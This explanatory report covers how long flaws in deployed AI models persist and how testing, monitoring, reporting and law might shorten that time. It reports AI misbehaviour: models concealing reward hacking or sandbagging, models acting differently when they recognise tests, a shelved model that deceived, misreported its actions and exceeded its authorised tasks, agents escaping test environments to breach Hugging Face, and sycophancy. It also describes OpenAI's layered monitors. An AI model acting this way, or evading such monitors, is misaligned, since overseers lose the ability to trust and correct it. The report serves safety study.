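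Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly drew usage from older Sonnets, so many of these switches were upgrades within one company's range. But users often stayed with older models. MIT FutureTech, in *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, found this surprising on a platform where switching is so simple, and suspected that trying out a replacement is more of a burden than it seems. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists the cost of migration and the testing a customer has already done on a model among the factors that determine demand.

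For example, a company whose customer service assistant uses a pinned version can switch by changing one name in its code, but it then has to rerun its tests, reword instructions that worked only with the old model, and check that the output still has the format its other software requires. If the new model comes from a different supplier, the company may also need a contract, a security review and a legal opinion on where its customers' data will go. An upgrade from the same supplier avoids most of this procurement work, which is probably one reason so many users stay within a family of models.

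Some integrators switch models only when the provider forces them to. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of these changes came after the official shutdown date. Half came more than 39 days after it.

More notice made late replacements much less common. Anthropic announced most of its retirements about two months ahead, and 89% of the replacements came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, and only 13% came late. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of notice, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which encourages planning. A firm date may also matter. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and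 developers moved off it at a steady rate of roughly 25 changes a week from February into July, with no rush around either date.

The typical change added 14 lines of code, so the amount of work can't explain the delays. In most cases, it seems, nobody was tracking the dates. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests. Some developers must have tested without writing it down, but many replacement models probably went into service without being compared with the old ones, so internal testing would not have delayed them.

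Kim's sample includes many hobby projects, and a missed deadline did not always break anything. In a manual check of genuine late changes, 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% were planned changes with no failure recorded in their notes. Businesses with paying customers presumably take more care, although popular projects in the sample were late as often as obscure ones.

A program can also fail unnoticed before a late switch. In about 8% of the genuine replacements that Kim's coders checked by hand, the program had been failing silently, usually because its error handling hid the fact that the model was missing. For example, one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

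### New users and new tasks

ChatGPT gained about 700 million weekly users in 18 months. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report, collected the figures that OpenAI has announced over the years:

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
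| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

A fault in the default model can therefore reach about 2.4 times as many people as in March 2025, shortly before the flattering GPT-4o update. An OpenAI product lead said that ChatGPT had gained roughly 100 million users in each of two successive 30-day periods, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Growth may have slowed since then. On December 2, OpenAI still put the number of users at more than 1.2 billion and said that over 100 million people pay, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

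All of these numbers come from the company, and a person who asks one question a week counts as much as one who works with ChatGPT all day.

Businesses have taken up AI more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, puts the share using AI at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, with 22% expected within six months. By July 2026 the share had reached about 22%. Between those dates, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported readings of 17% to 20%, so the rise was not smooth and a single reading deserves little weight.

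Survey figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones because the Census Bureau changed its question (Federal Reserve, 2026). It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about use in any business function. A firm that used a chatbot only to draft job advertisements could have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one.

The share also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. The 18% of firms that used AI at the turn of the year employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of the gap probably comes from employees using chatbots that their employers have never officially adopted. These employers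 can't test the models their staff rely on, and may not hear about the errors.

Counts of firms that use AI also don't measure its spread to new tasks within those firms. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously and act without waiting for a request. They can watch a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites with permission, and make purchases that the user confirms. OpenAI first offered them on its Pro plan and some business plans. In December it added them to the $20-a-month Plus plan and turned them on by default in corporate workspaces. A company that had used ChatGPT only to draft letters could now have an agent reading its correspondence, and the Census would count it as one AI-using firm before and after. A new kind of task can therefore spread among existing users almost as fast as a new default model.

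### How long a model stays

OpenAI now also removes models from ChatGPT quickly. The removal dates for the first three models below come from its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the date for GPT-5.5 is planned.

| Model | Release | Removal from ChatGPT | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | February 13, 2026 | 21 months, with a short break |
| GPT-5 (Instant and Thinking) | August 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 6 months |
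| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 11, 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | October 14, 2026 (planned) | 174 days |

A model's time as the newest is shorter still. GPT-5.1 had its successor, GPT-5.2, by December 2025, about a month after its own release.

Models last longer in the API. Kim notes that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, several other old models and the small reasoning model o4-mini for shutdown on October 23, 2026, when GPT-4 would be more than three and a half years old. Lifetimes seem to be shrinking there too. Kim cites trackers that put the usual life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months.

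A short life limits the harm a flaw can do, provided that the flaw leaves with the model. It also leaves less time for anyone to find the flaw. If the first useful report of a flaw takes a year on average, the chance that it arrives within 174 days is

1 − e^(−174/365) ≈ 38%

If a model stays in service for two years, there is an 86% chance that someone discovers the flaw in that time. In the remaining cases, the model goes out of service with the flaw still undiscovered, and its developer has no specific reason to look for it in the next model.

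Replacing a model also makes experience with it less useful. Over several months, regular users learn which kinds of questions it gets wrong, and integrators collect working instructions and tests for its known mistakes. After the replacement, they can't be sure how much of this still applies.

The two effects partly offset each other. If the new model closely resembles the old one, most of what people have learned remains useful, but the old flaws are likely to remain too, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. If it differs a lot, the old flaws may disappear, but what people have learned may no longer help, and they have to look for new flaws from scratch. Frequent replacement is safest when a developer changes only the parts it knows to be faulty, which is hard to do with a newly trained model.

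### What keeps an old model in service

A provider can switch off its own model at any time, but the products that depend on it will then stop working. That is a good reason to give long notice, and Kim's results support it. If the model is being retired because of a flaw, however, everyone who keeps using it remains exposed throughout the notice period. A provider should be ready to break some products over a dangerous flaw, but a sudden shutdown could easily do more harm than a mild one.

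Users can delay a model's withdrawal, as products can. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

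OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI says it used this feedback to improve the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to give users more control over the model's tone.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days was short notice by OpenAI's standards, since subscribers had three months' warning for GPT-5, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Users protested again, partly because the newer model had a colder personality, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Some called GPT-4o their best friend, but this time OpenAI went ahead with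 the removal.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that percentage refers to all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered over 900 million a week that month, about 900,000 people were choosing the model every day. Only paying customers could choose it, and 900,000 would be about 1.5% of the roughly 59 million consumers and businesses who paid. That is still a small minority, which made the model easier to retire than it would have been in August, when it was the default until the day OpenAI removed it.

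The delay matters because GPT-4o was still mildly sycophantic after the April 2025 rollback. For subscribers who went back to it after August, the response time for that flaw was 291 days instead of a little over three months.

OpenAI had a fair case for restoring the model. It had first removed the model without warning, people had built routines and work around it, and those who returned to it were choosing it over an available alternative. But users' choices are a poor guide when a model's flaw is flattery. Some of the people the model harmed most were probably among those most attached to it, who were the least likely to leave on their own. When users enjoy a flaw, they may petition to keep the model instead of giving the provider another reason to withdraw it.

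The February retirement applied only to ChatGPT. OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API, where developers could keep offering it to people who missed it.

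## Can testing, monitoring and reporting shorten the delay?

Some models now stay in ChatGPT for only a few months, which may be too short for users to find the rarer flaws. Developers can test models more thoroughly before release, monitor them more closely afterward, and make it easier for outsiders to report problems. Researchers have measured how well some pre-release tests work, but the figures for monitoring come mostly from the companies that do it.

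### Searching for a planted flaw

A search that finds nothing is hard to judge, because nobody knows whether there was a flaw to find. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in its reward signal and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model as a customer would, failed.

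Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave a team of three or four investigators five models. Two had learned to underperform on certain tests, as a model might if it were hiding a dangerous ability. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, at least a working week for each investigator, the team had caught one underperformer, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught the underperformer it had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

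Such experiments are expensive, and investigators can't repeat them once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent. They planted 14 flaws in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. Planting each flaw in four ways gave them 56 models, and they trained every model not to admit its flaw. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the flaw. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

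| Experiment | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, one model | Weights and training data for three teams, messages only for the fourth | Three days | Three of four teams found the flaw |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Messages, transcripts and internal activity | 160 person-hours | One of five models judged correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same models, with training allowed | 80 person-hours | Two of five |
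| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Messages | 25,000 tokens a run | Flaw found in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | Messages and raw text completion | 25,000 tokens a run | 58.0% |

With the best tool, a second model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the flawed model continued them outside the usual chat format. This worked very well on models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it. The flaw was much harder to find in models that had learned it from examples of the behavior and then received the stronger training against confession. The agent found it in only 22.2% of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

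An AI agent is cheap to run again, but repeated runs don't reliably find every flaw. If every run had an independent 22% chance of success, ten runs would find the flaw at least once about 92% of the time. But the 22% is an average across flaws that the agent nearly always finds and others that it nearly always misses. For example, some models argued against AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. On one such model, the agent found the flaw in one of 16 runs with chat alone. Ten runs also produce up to 100 guesses, and a developer would have to check them all without knowing whether any was right.

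Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates more of the search. It turns a short written description of a situation into a conversation of several turns with the model, then scores the transcript for worrying behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 of its standard descriptions on each model and gave the agent the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. The agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs with the transcripts, slightly less often than without them. It found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a flaw involving animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

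The transcripts seem to have distracted the agent. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted flaw. Petri's standard descriptions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Developers can write others, but the audit would still cover only what somebody thought to include, as with any offline evaluation.

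### Planted flaws and natural ones

These success rates may be higher or lower than the chance of finding a flaw in a commercial model. Planted flaws may be easier to find because the investigators know there is something to look for. Researchers also add them through short, narrow training, which leaves traces in the model's internal activity that a flaw picked up gradually might not. But the models were trained to conceal the planted flaws, which may make them harder to find, while ChatGPT had no such training when it flattered people or mentioned goblins.

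The results are encouraging for flaws that show in ordinary conversation. The agent reliably found flattery just by chatting. A similar audit would probably have found the flaw in the April 2025 GPT-4o update before release, though OpenAI's testers had already sensed a problem and the company released it anyway.

An agent can also find evidence of a flaw without recognizing the flaw. One planted flaw made the model special-case programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly. A tool that reads the model's internal activity found features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

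A model that recognizes a test can behave better in it than it would in use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about its oversight in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests. The testing organization Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

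Later figures look better but are hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice fewer tests, or may just mention them less. GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly all traditional tests when asked, yet Williams and colleagues found that it brought up alignment testing unprompted in at most 27% of samples. So a model's unprompted remarks can greatly understate what it can recognize.

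### A release that tests stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

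No customer ever used the model, so the public was never exposed to these flaws. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and in this case it publicly did so.

The case is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody expects. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly gone where they were not allowed that summer, so by September the company knew what to test for. It could also compare the model with its predecessor, which makes a deterioration easier to see than a fault both versions share. The press accounts give neither the rates of misbehavior nor the threshold the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was close.

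Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. If OpenAI rewarded persistence in training, that reward could also have taught the model to press on without permission, though this is a guess. OpenAI had not yet found the cause of the behavior when it shelved the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model and to reward the correct behavior in training. Those versions will also need testing, because they could inherit the tendency if its cause lies in the base model.

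### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's replay method, a new model responds to recent real conversations, which avoids much of the problem of models recognizing tests. The method also produces forecasts that the company can check after release. Williams and colleagues applied it to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the rate of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

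OpenAI's older method uses prompts that have caused trouble before, and it covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the replays got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older method, which is only slightly better than chance. OpenAI reports that the rates predicted by the replays were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a flaw affected 10 responses in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

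For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers did almost as well by simply assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The replays were more accurate than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and were no more accurate on average. They did better where it mattered, in eight of the 11 categories with substantial changes, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

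The replays can also reveal new flaws. The habit of passing off calculations as web searches first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have exposed it before launch. They concede that this is only one behavior, that it was fairly common, and that it was found in retrospect.

Most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold miss on the same habit in GPT-5.4, came from differences between the replay software and the live service. OpenAI can probably fix much of that. Had the replay matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But other limits are more basic:

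- The main experiments left out business customers, the API, Codex and conversations with attached files, so they reveal little about what happens inside integrators' products.
- Each replay covers a single answer, while some flaws build up over a long conversation.
- Past conversations can't show what people will ask once a model has new abilities.

Agents pose a further difficulty, because a realistic replay would let an untested model act on live systems and perhaps do the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of similar actions, a third model asked to identify the genuine session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked this information, the figure was 11.6%. The experiment used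 about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

Outsiders have no access to such records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. This accuracy is poor for a forecast, but an outside auditor could run the same test on models from several companies.

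### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a new model to 1% of its users and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the model would give a billion responses a day at full release, a flaw appears in one of every 1,000 responses, one occurrence in 10,000 leads to a useful report, and the developer needs three days after the first report to remove the flaw. At full release, the first report arrives after about 14 minutes on average, but the flaw occurs a million times a day, or about three million times before the developer removes it. With 1% of users, the first report takes about a day on average, and the flaw occurs about 40,000 times in all.

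The same precaution does very little for a rare flaw. If the flaw appears in one response per million, the first useful report from 1% of users will take 1,000 days on average, so a two-week trial has a 1.4% chance of producing one. The developer then releases the model to everyone, somewhat too confident that it has no such flaw.

The trial also has to last long enough for users to complain and for somebody to act on the complaints. OpenAI rolled out the April 2025 update of GPT-4o over two days, and nearly all users had it before the company accepted that it was faulty.

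Besides relying on complaints, developers can examine conversations themselves, but they have to protect users' privacy. OpenAI's replays use only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and software removes identifying details first. Anthropic described a different method, called Clio, in 2024. In Clio, a model summarizes each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups rather than individual conversations. Clio discards groups with too few users.

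That last rule protects people whose conversations are unusual enough to identify them. It also hides flaws that have affected only a few people, so this kind of analysis is better at finding widespread patterns than early cases. A summary of what a user asked for also may not show that the answer was false.

### From an alert to a stop

Monitoring software can catch some misconduct while it is happening. OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behavior running in the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. On October 29, 2026, it described a much larger system with four layers:

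1. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They forward whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent examines the full history and can run code to test its suspicions.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the history with network records before alerting a person.

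The random 5% is meant to catch misconduct that the classifiers don't recognize. If an unfamiliar kind occurs 100 times, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one case reaches the second layer this way, compared with 5% if it occurs once. The language model in the second layer still has to detect the problem.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

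OpenAI ran this monitoring test itself and has published no independent check. It had also studied the incident in detail before expanding its monitoring, so detecting the same activity is only limited evidence that the system would catch new kinds of misconduct. Even an alert might not have changed the outcome. A security tool raised one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it let the hacking test continue.

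The September 20 incident is better evidence because it was real. Business Today reported that the alert came within 15 minutes, but the shutdown failed and the training run continued for about ten times as long, so faster detection would have helped very little. A working shutdown would have prevented most of the exposure.

Even so, 15 minutes is much shorter than the ten weeks OpenAI took to understand what its agents had been doing from May to July. Anthropic could probably have shortened its delay similarly. It conceded that closer real-time monitoring of its test logs would likely have caught its models' break-ins sooner, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Discovers More AI Agent Containment Breaches During Hacking Probe*.

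Most of this monitoring takes place inside the company. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as its staff's use of Codex, but only part of the external use of its models. The monitors are designed to detect deception, unauthorized actions and tampering with tests, not a false date in a customer's summary or a slight decline in code quality.

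### Reports from outside

Anyone can make a useful report, but someone who finds a flaw today may not know whom to tell, and may break a provider's terms of use by investigating it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws, modeled on how software companies receive reports of security holes.

Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw so that others can reproduce it, and estimates how serious it is. Providers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not just security problems, and would promise not to sue or ban people who investigate in good faith. A coordination center would pass each report to all the providers and other parties that the flaw might affect.

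A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on a competitor's model, and "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. If a researcher reports a flaw to only one provider, the others may take months to find it. Sharing reports more widely could help integrators even more, because they usually can't inspect the model and may not know that a strange result in their own product has the same cause as problems at hundreds of other companies.

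Better reporting also reduces the number of times a flaw occurs before discovery, which wider use of a model does not. If a clear form and a known address raised the share of occurrences that lead to a useful report from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the flaw would occur a tenth as many times before discovery. A form could also save professionals time. After understanding its findings, the team that made ChatGPT recite its training data spent 30 days preparing them for OpenAI.

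The drawbacks are familiar from computer security. An open channel attracts many poor reports that somebody has to sort. Telling 20 companies about a dangerous flaw before any of them has fixed it also makes a leak more likely, so the center would have to delay some reports or send them to fewer companies. Reporting forms also don't help with flaws that users enjoy or can't see.

### What the law requires

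Three sets of rules oblige developers of the most capable models to report incidents to a public authority.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | A serious incident: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | A critical safety incident: for example, death or injury after a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California |
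| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| Who is told | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
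| Must the developer tell integrators? | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

These laws are meant for disasters, and few of the flaws users have encountered in ordinary products would trigger them. The degraded Claude models, the goblins and the extra factual errors in GPT-6 Luna would not. The flattering GPT-4o might have triggered the law in Europe if OpenAI had learned that it had contributed to a death, but giving bad advice to millions of people would not have been enough.

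Integrators would normally learn of an incident only from the developer's announcement, the press or a regulator that chose to pass it on. The AI Act requires developers to give integrators documentation on a model's capabilities and limits and to keep it up to date, but this is slower and less specific than a warning. Integrators that build high-risk products, such as hiring software, will have a separate EU duty to report incidents themselves, but the rules it depends on do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

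All of the deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident. If a model causes serious harm for 200 days before its developer finds out, the developer must report it by day 203 under a 72-hour rule and by day 215 under a 15-day rule. The 12-day difference may matter a great deal to people still in danger, but neither rule shortens the first 200 days. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told the Australian agency. A deadline could have shortened that part of the delay, but not the weeks before, when nobody at the company was looking.

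A deadline of this kind may even slightly discourage companies from searching, since they may find incidents they must report if they read their old logs. A law has to require developers to look for flaws if it is to shorten discovery itself. Article 55 of the AI Act partly does this by also requiring them to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing. The time saved will depend on how good the tests are, and the AuditBench agent missed the planted flaw in 42% of runs even with its best tool.
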